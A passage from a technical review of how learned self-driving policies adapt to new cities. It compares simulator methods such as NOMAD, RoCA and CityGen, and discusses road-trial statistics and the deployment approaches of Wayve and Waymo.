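| Self-play on Singapore's map without the clone | about 99% | about 0.65–0.70 |
| NOMAD, range of the best versions | 87.3–94.3% | 0.757–0.770 |
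| Recorded human drives, rounded to the policy's possible actions | 88.3% | 0.806 |

NOMAD did better than a policy cloned from 3,200 scenes of human driving in Singapore itself. Training took a billion simulated steps and 72 hours on one data-centre graphics processor. Self-play alone, without the penalty, almost always reached the goal but drove less like a person.

During adaptation, the part of the realism score that covers staying on the road rose from about 0.55 to more than 0.87. This more than offset a fall from about 0.51 to 0.42 in the part that covers speed, acceleration and turning, so the overall rise doesn't mean that the cars moved more like Singapore's drivers.

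The failures changed in the same way:

| Cause of failure | Boston clone in Singapore | After NOMAD | Singapore clone in Boston | After NOMAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left the road | 33.3% | 0.6% | 18.8% | 1.3% |
| Collided | 1.2% | 0.4% | 3.1% | 1.5% |
| Both | 2.7% | 0.3% | 8.1% | 1.1% |
| Ran out of time | 20.5% | 6.5% | 33.3% | 9.7% |
| All failures | 57.7% | 7.7% | 63.3% | 13.6% |

In Singapore, fewer departures from the road account for 35 of the 50 percentage points gained. On one narrow street, two cars driven by the Boston clone left the road within 2.4 seconds, while the adapted policy kept them in their lanes. In most of the remaining failures, the car runs out of time. Some of these cars were too cautious beside rows of parked vehicles, which the policy rarely encountered in training because the map does not mark kerbside parking.

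NOMAD also worked when adapting policies from Singapore to Pittsburgh, where its best versions succeeded in 80–86% of scenes. Its gains were similar from Boston to Pittsburgh, although traffic drives on the right in both cities.

#### What the gain measures

The Boston clone's success rate fell by only 13.5 points in Singapore, whereas NOMAD added at least 45 points. Much of NOMAD's gain must therefore come from fixing weaknesses the clone already had in Boston. Compounding error is probably one of them, because self-play puts the policy in situations created by its own mistakes. NOMAD's headline figures don't show how much of the gain comes from reducing these errors and how much from adapting to unfamiliar roads.

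The practice maps and the test scenes also come from the same Singapore district, so the result applies to streets that the operator has mapped and the policy has practised on, which is what a local service needs.

In the main test, copies of the policy drove all the moving vehicles. Success was lower when the other vehicles replayed recorded human drives, because they didn't respond to the policy's car, but NOMAD still succeeded far more often than the clone. Mixing copies from separate training runs made almost no difference, so the copies had not just learned habits that worked only with each other. These tests don't show how people would react to the car. Wang, Rahmani and colleagues also acknowledge that the policy can't learn local courtesies from a map.

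The paper doesn't report how the adapted policy drives back in Boston. The penalty offers little protection against worse driving there, because it compares the policy with the clone only in situations that arise during practice in Singapore. An operator could avoid this problem by keeping a separate version of the policy for each city.

### Why TerraZero found no home advantage

To test whether the new city's map is necessary, Wang, Rahmani and colleagues gave the Boston clone the same self-play training in Boston and then tested it in Singapore. It did better than the original clone, but its success levelled off well below NOMAD's and its realism barely improved. They conclude that what a policy learns through self-play is largely specific to the city where it trains.

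*TerraZero* points the other way, since its policy trained only on American cities was as realistic in Singapore as the one whose training included Singapore. The two experiments differ in several respects:

| | Boston-only test for NOMAD | TerraZero's transfer study |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | Boston clone, with a penalty for departing from it | Self-play without human demonstrations |
| Randomisation | Same reward and controls for every vehicle | Random vehicle sizes, rewards and responses to the controls, plus scripted hazards |
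| Practice scenes | Recorded scenes from Boston | Random placements in three American cities |
| Test scenes in Singapore | 800 | About 100 |
| Measures | Success and realism | Realism and a safety score |

The choice of measures probably isn't the main explanation. NOMAD's realism in Singapore was 0.08–0.09 above the clone's, and self-play in Boston produced little of that gain. An advantage this large from training in the test city should have shown in TerraZero's realism scores, even with only 100 scenes. A smaller advantage in reaching the goal could have gone unnoticed.

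The starting policy is a more plausible explanation. During practice in Boston, the clone's habits are usually harmless, so the penalty keeps them in place. In Singapore the same habits make cars drive off the road, so the reward pushes the policy to change them. Randomisation could also matter, because a policy that has practised with many vehicle sizes and control responses may depend less on Boston's lane widths.

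Part of NOMAD's lead may also come from the number and variety of its training scenes, regardless of which city supplied the map. NOMAD trained on 25,600 generated scenes, while Boston's training set has only 3,200 recorded ones.

An experiment with eight kinds of policy could distinguish between these explanations. Researchers would train the policies on generated scenes from either Boston or Singapore, with or without the clone and its penalty, and with or without randomisation. They would give every policy the same number of training scenes and steps, then test it for success and realism on the same 800 Singapore scenes. The home advantage would be the score after training on Singapore scenes minus the score after training on Boston scenes.

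If this advantage disappears whenever randomisation is on, varied practice can replace the local map. If it disappears only without the clone, the penalty ties the policy to its home city. If it is small in all four comparisons, the original difference came mostly from the number or type of practice scenes. If it is large in all four, the next explanation to test would be TerraZero's wider choice of maps, although TerraZero's policy trained on Las Vegas alone also transferred well. With five training runs of each kind, each using as much processor time as NOMAD's, the experiment would take 2,880 processor-hours.

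### Twenty new scenes and the problem of forgetting

*To Route or to Adapt?* also tried adapting the planner by training it on 20 scenes from the suburban district and 200 from its original areas. A program scored the plans using the map and the route, so this method, like NOMAD, needs no human driving data from the new area. The suburban scenes contained no other vehicles. Training took about five minutes on one consumer graphics processor.

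The average offset over the three new maps was 6.9 metres, compared with 12.4 metres for the nearest expert on the same scenes. Only one of the three maps had supplied training scenes, so some of the benefit carried over to the other two.

The experiment also measured how adaptation affected performance in the four original areas. The version with the lowest offset on the new maps, 4.0 metres, was trained without the 200 old scenes. Its offsets in the original areas rose by a total of 37.8 metres, an average of more than 9 metres per area. With the old scenes included, the total rise was only 0.9 metres. Replaying old scenes is an easy precaution for any operator that wants one policy for all its cities.

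#### Leaving out one nuPlan city

In a separate test, the researchers further trained a planner already trained on nuPlan, using three of the four cities, and measured its offset in the fourth. The last column below gives the average offset of the three versions whose further training included the test city.

| Test city | Before (m) | Further training without the city (m) | Further training with the city (m) |
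|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 2.17 | 1.63 | 1.71 |
| Pittsburgh | 4.51 | 3.40 | 3.30 |
| Las Vegas | 1.86 | 1.34 | 1.35 |
| Singapore | 8.64 | 5.60 | 5.38 |

Averaged over three runs, including the test city made almost no difference. Leaving Singapore out worsened its result by 0.22 metres, less than the standard deviation of 0.78 metres between runs. These averages don't support the suggestion from an earlier single run that the benefit carries over only partly to Singapore.

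The test cities may not have been new to the planner. The researchers left each one out of the further training, but the original training on nuPlan had probably included it.

The planner also drove worse after the further training. In nuPlan's closed-loop simulator, where other vehicles react, its score fell in all four left-out cities. In Singapore it fell from 0.858 to 0.598, and the score for staying on the drivable area fell from 0.97 to 0.76. This casts doubt on the result with 20 new scenes, which comes only from open-loop tests. That version has not yet run on the researchers' test vehicle.

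Fine-tuning on local scenes is meant to adapt a planner to unfamiliar roads. Unlike NOMAD's self-play, it doesn't expose the planner to the build-up of its own mistakes during training. This may be one reason lower offsets did not produce better driving.

### Reading the traffic code

LLaDA, the system in *Driving Everywhere with Large Language Model Policy Adaptation*, uses a language model to correct plans that would break the local traffic code. The code includes rules that a map doesn't show, such as whether drivers may turn right on a red light. If a policy from San Francisco planned to turn right on red in New York City, for example, the language model could find the ban and change the plan so that the car waits for green.

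This correction handles changed rules, which a policy cannot learn from more practice or better images. It should also not worsen driving in the original city, provided the system loads the right code for each place, because it leaves the driving policy unchanged.

The method can't cover customs that aren't in any traffic code, such as the Pittsburgh left, or driving that depends on the shape of the road. LLaDA and NOMAD therefore solve different problems, and an operator could use both.

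### Unlabelled images from the new city

Camera policies must also handle unfamiliar buildings, light and road surfaces. *CityGen* creates training images that look like the new city. It draws the outlines of lanes and vehicles in a labelled Singapore scene as each camera would see them. A vision-language model describes the look of unlabelled Boston images. An image generator then combines these outlines with the description to produce a Boston-like image with Singapore's road layout. The original labels still fit, so the Boston images don't need to be annotated.

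The researchers also introduced a test called CityTransfer, in which models train on all the Singapore scenes in nuScenes and are tested on all the Boston scenes. Training first on the generated images and then on real Singapore images raised the precision of a vehicle detector from 10.2 to 13.1 out of 100. For a model that labels parts of the scene as seen from above, the overlap between its labelled areas and the correct ones rose from 43.5% to 50.8%.

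UniAD's average L2 planning error in Boston was 0.98 metres when it was adapted using images generated from descriptions of Boston, and 1.17 metres when the descriptions were of Singapore. The look of the new city therefore helped, beyond the benefit of having extra images. The test was open-loop, so it doesn't show whether the car would drive better.

CityGen addresses unfamiliar appearance but not unfamiliar roads or rules. Its Boston-like streets keep Singapore's left-hand traffic, so it might teach the policy to wrongly associate Boston's appearance with driving on the left. The final training on real Singapore images should limit any harm to performance there, although the researchers measured performance only in Boston.

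#### Learning while driving

Test-time adaptation changes a model during use, one camera frame at a time. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving*, from November 2026, combines two signals that need no labels. The first is how uncertain the model is about what it perceives. For an output with probability q, such as "there is a car here", the uncertainty is

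−q ln q − (1 − q) ln(1 − q),

which is highest at q = 0.5 and falls towards zero as the model becomes sure. The second signal is the distance between the car's present position and the position that the model predicted for it one frame earlier.

Each update is meant to reduce both. Since small errors could accumulate over many frames, the method keeps every changed parameter close to its recent average. It also cancels any update that doesn't improve the earlier prediction of the car's position. For SparseDrive, the method changes 7,680 of 86 million parameters and takes about 18 milliseconds per frame.

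The Boston-trained SparseDrive had much higher collision rates in Singapore, which shows that some correction is needed. The study's main experiments, however, add noise, fog or snow to images. Across six models, the method reversed on average 36% of the increase in L2 error and 30% of the increase in collision rate caused by severe noise. Noise doesn't change the roads or traffic rules, so these averages don't measure how much adaptation would help in a new city.

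The second signal may also be weaker in closed loop, when the model controls the car. In the nuScenes recordings a human is driving, so the car's present position shows what a competent driver just did. In closed loop, the position would mostly reflect the model's own plan, including its mistakes. In one closed-loop example from the study, the adapted model avoided a collision, but a single example is not enough to tell whether the signal is weaker there.

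Test-time adaptation mainly addresses unfamiliar images. It can make a model more confident without making it more accurate, and it cannot identify a changed traffic rule before the car breaks it. In the nuScenes tests, the researchers restored the original parameters after each scene, which also protects driving in the original city. If an operator kept the changes, they could still affect the car's driving when it returned there.

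*To Route or to Adapt?* also found that a low average offset can be misleading. An older test-time method reduced the offset to 3.4 metres, but the planner was producing almost the same path in every scene. Another method, which adjusted the planner according to its geographical position, reached 5.3 metres by planning to travel at walking speed.

### Adding human demonstrations

RoCA, the method of Yasarla and colleagues, allows a direct comparison of training with no new data, with unlabelled data and with human demonstrations. It adds a library of 7,168 learned examples to a camera-based driving model, each paired with a path that a human drove. When a new scene arrives, RoCA finds the group of examples that fits best and predicts

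path = m + k K⁻¹ W.

Here m is the average path in the group, k lists the similarities between the new scene and each example, K holds the similarities among the examples, and W holds the differences between their paths and m. Suppose only one example resembles the scene, with a similarity of 0.8, and the examples are unlike each other. The predicted path then lies 80% of the way from the average path to that example's path. RoCA also estimates the prediction's uncertainty, which is 1 − 0.8² = 0.36 here and would be 0.99 with a similarity of 0.1, plus a small allowance for noise in both cases.

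The driving model learns to match these predictions, first in its home city. In a new city without labels, RoCA's predictions take the place of human paths. The table shows open-loop results for models moved from Boston to Singapore:

| Training | VAD: L2 error | VAD: collision rate | SparseDrive: L2 error | SparseDrive: collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston only | 1.25 m | 0.43% | 0.90 m | 0.17% |
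| Boston only, with RoCA | 1.18 m | 0.21% | 0.79 m | 0.15% |
| RoCA with unlabelled Singapore data | 1.03 m | 0.19% | 0.71 m | 0.13% |
| Ordinary training on human paths from Singapore | 1.19 m | 0.26% | 0.54 m | 0.11% |
| RoCA with human paths from Singapore | 0.95 m | 0.18% | 0.49 m | 0.10% |

Both models did best when trained on human demonstrations with RoCA. How much the demonstrations add depends on the model. For VAD, unlabelled data with RoCA was better than ordinary training on human paths, while for SparseDrive it was worse. The collision rates are very low, so small differences may be due to chance. If the tests used only nuScenes' standard validation set of about 6,000 samples, a difference of 0.08 percentage points would be at most five samples.

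RoCA can also choose which demonstrations to label by picking the scenes where its predictions are most uncertain. With 15% of the Singapore data chosen this way, SparseDrive's L2 error was 0.56 metres and its collision rate 0.10%, close to the results with all the data. Based on the size of the Singapore training set in *CityGen*, 15% is about 1,900 moments, or 16 minutes of driving at two moments a second. Someone still has to record the full collection that RoCA chooses from.

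Training on a small amount of data can make a policy worse. Ordinary training on a random 5% of the data barely changed SparseDrive's L2 error but raised its collision rate from 0.17% to 0.20%.

Without labels from the new city, RoCA helps mainly with unfamiliar inputs. The human paths in its library come from the original city, so it could reinforce Boston's driving customs in Singapore. Demonstrations by Singapore drivers can correct this, but they could also overwrite behaviour that is right in Boston. Yasarla and colleagues report scores only for the new city. An operator using one policy in both cities would need to keep Boston scenes in the training data and give the policy a way to identify the city.

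## What driving in new cities on public roads shows

Researchers tested nearly all of these adaptation methods in simulators or on recordings, but companies have driven learned systems on public roads in hundreds of cities. These drives are closed-loop and take place among local drivers, but they measure generalisation only if the company sets them up as a test.

### What a road trial would need

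The company would have to list the places its training data came from, in enough detail to distinguish new districts from new cities. It would also have to choose its routes in advance, for example by drawing starting points and destinations at random. A team that picks its route on the day can avoid the junctions its car handles badly.

Most trials have a safety driver, so generalisation can be measured by how often that person takes over. Nervous drivers take over sooner than relaxed ones, so the trial needs a fixed rule, such as counting every takeover that the team did not plan. The generalisation gap is the difference in takeover rate between the new city and a familiar one, with the same software and the same rule in both. Suppose safety drivers take over 50 times in 5,000 kilometres at home and 75 times in 5,000 kilometres in a new city. If the takeovers are independent, the difference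 of 25 has a standard error of √(50 + 75), or about 11, so it is probably real. A few thousand kilometres per city can therefore reveal a clear rise in common mistakes.

Showing that serious crashes are rare takes far more distance. If a car fails at an average rate of λ per kilometre, its probability of driving d kilometres without a failure is e^(−λd). If it does drive that far without a failure, we can rule out, with 95% confidence, any λ that makes this probability less than 5%, which means any λ above (ln 20)/d, or about 3/d. To show that failures are rarer than one every K kilometres, the car must therefore drive about 3K kilometres without a failure, or about 4.7K kilometres if it has one.

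Human crash rates are a natural choice for K. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, publishes how many fewer crashes its cars have had than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. The human rates below follow from Waymo's June 2026 analysis, which covers about 354 million kilometres.

| Type of crash | Human drivers have one every | Failure-free distance needed |
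|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.41 million km | 1.2 million km |
| Airbag deployed | 0.95 million km | 2.9 million km |
| Serious or fatal injury | 7.1 million km | 21 million km |

In Atlanta, Waymo's cars drove 8.7 million kilometres without a crash that caused serious injury. Human drivers would have had about 1.2 such crashes over the same distance. A fleet as safe as human drivers would still have a 30% chance (e^(−1.2)) of having none, so this result alone is weak evidence that Waymo's cars are safer. The reductions in airbag deployments (94%) and injury crashes (86%) relative to human drivers are better evidence, because these crashes are common enough for the differences to be statistically significant.

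The calculation assumes that the failure rate stays constant. A software update can change it, and a clean record in one city doesn't put an upper limit on the rate in a city with different roads.

### Wayve's tour

In 2025 Wayve set out to drive a single end-to-end model in 500 cities, without HD maps or region-specific retraining. Wayve's *Driving the World, Sight Unseen* (2025) covers the first 90 cities, which took 90 days and were in Europe, North America and Asia. The cars drove for more than 10,000 hours under human supervision, about half of them in dense urban areas. The routes included stormy highways in Montana, hairpin bends in the Swiss Alps and narrow back streets in Yokohama.

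Wayve's test fleet had never driven in 62% of these cities, but only 14%, or about 13 cities, were entirely absent from the training data. For another 47%, Wayve had a small amount of data from carmakers or other partners. The tour therefore tested far extrapolation in at most those 13 or so cities.

Even some of those may not count as new cities. In slides about the tour, Wayve gives Varese in Italy and Minato in Japan as examples of cities without data. Minato is probably the central Tokyo ward, and Tokyo is one of the four places where Wayve's own fleet collects training data, along with London, Stuttgart and the San Francisco Bay Area. Driving in a new ward of Tokyo would be near extrapolation.

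Wayve's written account shows that one model could drive under supervision in very different places. But it gives no number of takeovers, crashes or kilometres, and it doesn't explain how the team chose its routes. Readers therefore can't tell how often a human had to take over, or whether this happened more often in Varese than in London.

The tour was also too short to provide much evidence about crashes. At an assumed average of 30 km/h, 10,000 hours is 300,000 kilometres. Driving that far without a failure would show only that failures are rarer than one every 100,000 kilometres. Human drivers have an injury crash about once every 410,000 kilometres.

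Wayve (2026) later said it was the only company to have driven "zero-shot" in over 500 cities in a single year. If the share of cities missing from the training data was the same as in the first 90, only about 70 of the 500 were missing from it.

### From British roads to American ones

In late October 2024, Wayve expanded to the United States, where traffic keeps right and the road rules were new to its model. According to the trade magazine Autonomous Vehicle International, the model approached its British level of performance after training on 500 hours of additional American data.

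This implies the model did worse in America at first, and that a modest amount of local data recovered most of the loss. That is a good result for adaptation, but it suggests zero-shot transfer between the two countries was not good enough. Signs, road layouts, driving side and local habits all changed together, so we can't tell from this result which of them caused the model the most difficulty.

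The American data may have helped in other countries too. EV Magazine's *Wayve Generalizable AI* reproduces a Wayve graph in which models trained on both British and American data had a lower loss, a measure of error, even on driving in Germany, which was not in their training data. This fits the simulator evidence for varied training, although a lower loss doesn't guarantee better closed-loop driving. The result is evidence for more varied data, rather than just more data, only if the models in the graph were trained on equal amounts.

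### A supervised service in a familiar city

Wayve's first public service began in London on 3 September 2026 through the ride-hailing company Uber. The cars can go anywhere in London except its airports, according to *Uber and Wayve begin supervised autonomous rides in London* (Nordqvist, 2026). A trained driver sits behind the wheel on every trip. Transport for London approved up to 15 cars for one year. Wayve has tested its cars in London since 2018, so the service can't show how well they drive in an unseen city.

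Popa (2026) explains in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* that the driver is there for legal reasons. Wayve and Uber chose to license the cars as private hire vehicles, which requires a human who is ready to intervene and stays legally responsible for the journey. A separate permit scheme has allowed driverless trials since May 2026, but no company in London had completed the scheme's first stage by early September. So neither the driver's presence nor a clean record with a driver on board would prove whether the car needs one.

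### How Waymo prepares a city

Waymo removes the human only after a long series of local steps. In April 2026, Waymo (2026) described the order in London:

1. The company tested its cars on a closed course.
2. Local professionals drove them by hand for tens of thousands of miles.
3. Engineers used the data from these drives to train the software in a simulated London.
4. The cars began to drive themselves on London's roads, with a specialist behind the wheel.

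Waymo's *Safe, Routine, Ready* (2025) describes a similar routine for every new city. The company compares the software's driving with a proven baseline, looks for local peculiarities, refines the software where necessary and validates it on the road and in simulation. It says these peculiarities are "becoming fewer with every city", which would be good evidence of transfer, but it gives no numbers.

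Waymo also makes an HD map. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) explains that maps speed up validation, so that the service can be driverless from the first passenger trip. The car uses the map as another input alongside its sensors. The map helps most in poor visibility and on complicated roads, and it leaves more computing power for anything new, such as a detour or a temporary stop sign.

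Waymo's main model also uses road graphs. It predicts HD maps and represents the scene partly through explicit objects and "roadgraph elements", according to *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025). Waymo says these explicit parts make it easier to check planned paths, run simulations and grade the driving. It doesn't claim that they improve transfer to new cities, and it reports no comparison with a version that lacks them.

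Waymo's preparation for Las Vegas took about 20 months from the first announcement to the public opening. Claims Journal (2025) reported in January 2025 that the company would test there, starting with manual driving through the densest and most complex areas. In July 2026 Waymo was preparing to run driverless cars for its employees, and the public service opened in September. Some of the 20 months may have gone into permits or the new vans that make up most of the local fleet. Waymo can also prepare several cities at once, since Denver, San Diego and Tampa had all opened two weeks earlier (Popa, 2026).

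After this preparation, Waymo's cars had 82% fewer injury crashes and 95% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would have had, according to the company's analysis of 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. The analysis covers Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco, but none of the cities where its service opened in 2026. It shows that Waymo's whole process has worked in several places with different roads and traffic, but not how the software would have driven there without local maps, data and refinement.

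Waymo (2023) describes how its engineers run the software in a virtual replica of each new place to see how it generalises. Comparing the software's score in that test, before any local refinement, with its score in a familiar city would give a generalisation gap. Waymo may well have measured this gap, but its accounts of the process don't include it.

### The case for each approach

In Claims Journal's *Wayve Courts Automakers With AI Driving System That Learns Like Humans* (2026), Wayve's chief executive, Alex Kendall, argues that the company can enter new markets quickly because it doesn't have to map roads or write code for local quirks. HD maps are expensive and cover few streets, so a system that works without them could serve far more places. Wayve's engineers add that programmed safety rules become brittle in unusual situations because nobody can write rules for everything that might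 happen.

Waymo replies that end-to-end models alone can't guarantee safety at scale, so it adds a separate onboard system that checks every planned path against physical limits and traffic laws. *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (Axios, 2026) points out that this argument also helps Waymo commercially, since it raises the standard that newer rivals would have to meet. Wayve also has a commercial interest, because it sells software to carmakers who want to avoid city-by-city work.

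Neither of the two outside experts quoted by Claims Journal favours one approach overall. Siddartha Khastgir, who studies safe autonomy at the University of Warwick, expects end-to-end models to be faster to develop and deploy but wouldn't call either approach safer. Phil Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University thinks Wayve's way of handling unusual situations is one of several that might succeed. He expects safe driverless deployment across the United States to take at least another decade.

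Waymo's and Wayve's approaches overlap, since Waymo also trains its model end to end and Wayve also collects local data where it can. They differ more on how much local work to do before removing the human driver. Proving that a car is safe in a new city is a separate task from learning to drive well there, and it takes far more driving. Wayve's model needed only 500 hours of data, or about 15,000 kilometres at 30 km/h, to drive nearly as well in America as in Britain. Showing that it has fewer serious crashes than human drivers would take at least 21 million kilometres, with or without a map.

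### Supervised and driverless city counts

Crash records can leave out most of a car's dangerous mistakes when a safety driver is there to correct them. Suppose a car would crash once every 10,000 kilometres on its own, and the safety driver prevents 99% of those crashes. Over 300,000 kilometres, the car would have about 30 crashes without the driver. With the driver, it would average 0.3 crashes and have a 74% chance of having none. Publishing the number of takeovers would reveal the difference, but engineers would still have to work out which takeovers prevented a crash.

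| | Wayve's tour | Wayve in London | Waymo's driverless service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 90 in the first stage, over 500 in the year | 1 | 14 on 1 September 2026 |
| Human behind the wheel | Yes | Yes | No |
| Local driving data beforehand | None for about 13 of the first 90 | Yes | Yes |
| Local HD map | No | No | Yes |

Comparing 500 with 14 therefore doesn't show which company's software generalises better. Wayve's tour tested a model in many places with little preparation and a human ready to correct it, whereas Waymo prepares extensively before running a service that has to handle every trip without a driver. Waymo uses the term "false summit" for improving a driver-assistance system until it is fully autonomous, because a supervising human may handle situations that the software would otherwise have to resolve.

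The word "city" can refer to areas of very different sizes. Waymo's service in Las Vegas initially covered about 62 square kilometres, while Wayve's cars cover all of Greater London except the airports, an area about 25 times as large.

The number of cities with driverless service also depends on the law. Waymo (2026) says that Massachusetts would have to legalise driverless cars before the company could offer driverless rides in Boston, where it has already tested on cobbles, narrow alleys and roundabouts. Boston's absence from the list of driverless cities therefore doesn't show that Waymo's software can't handle the city's roads.
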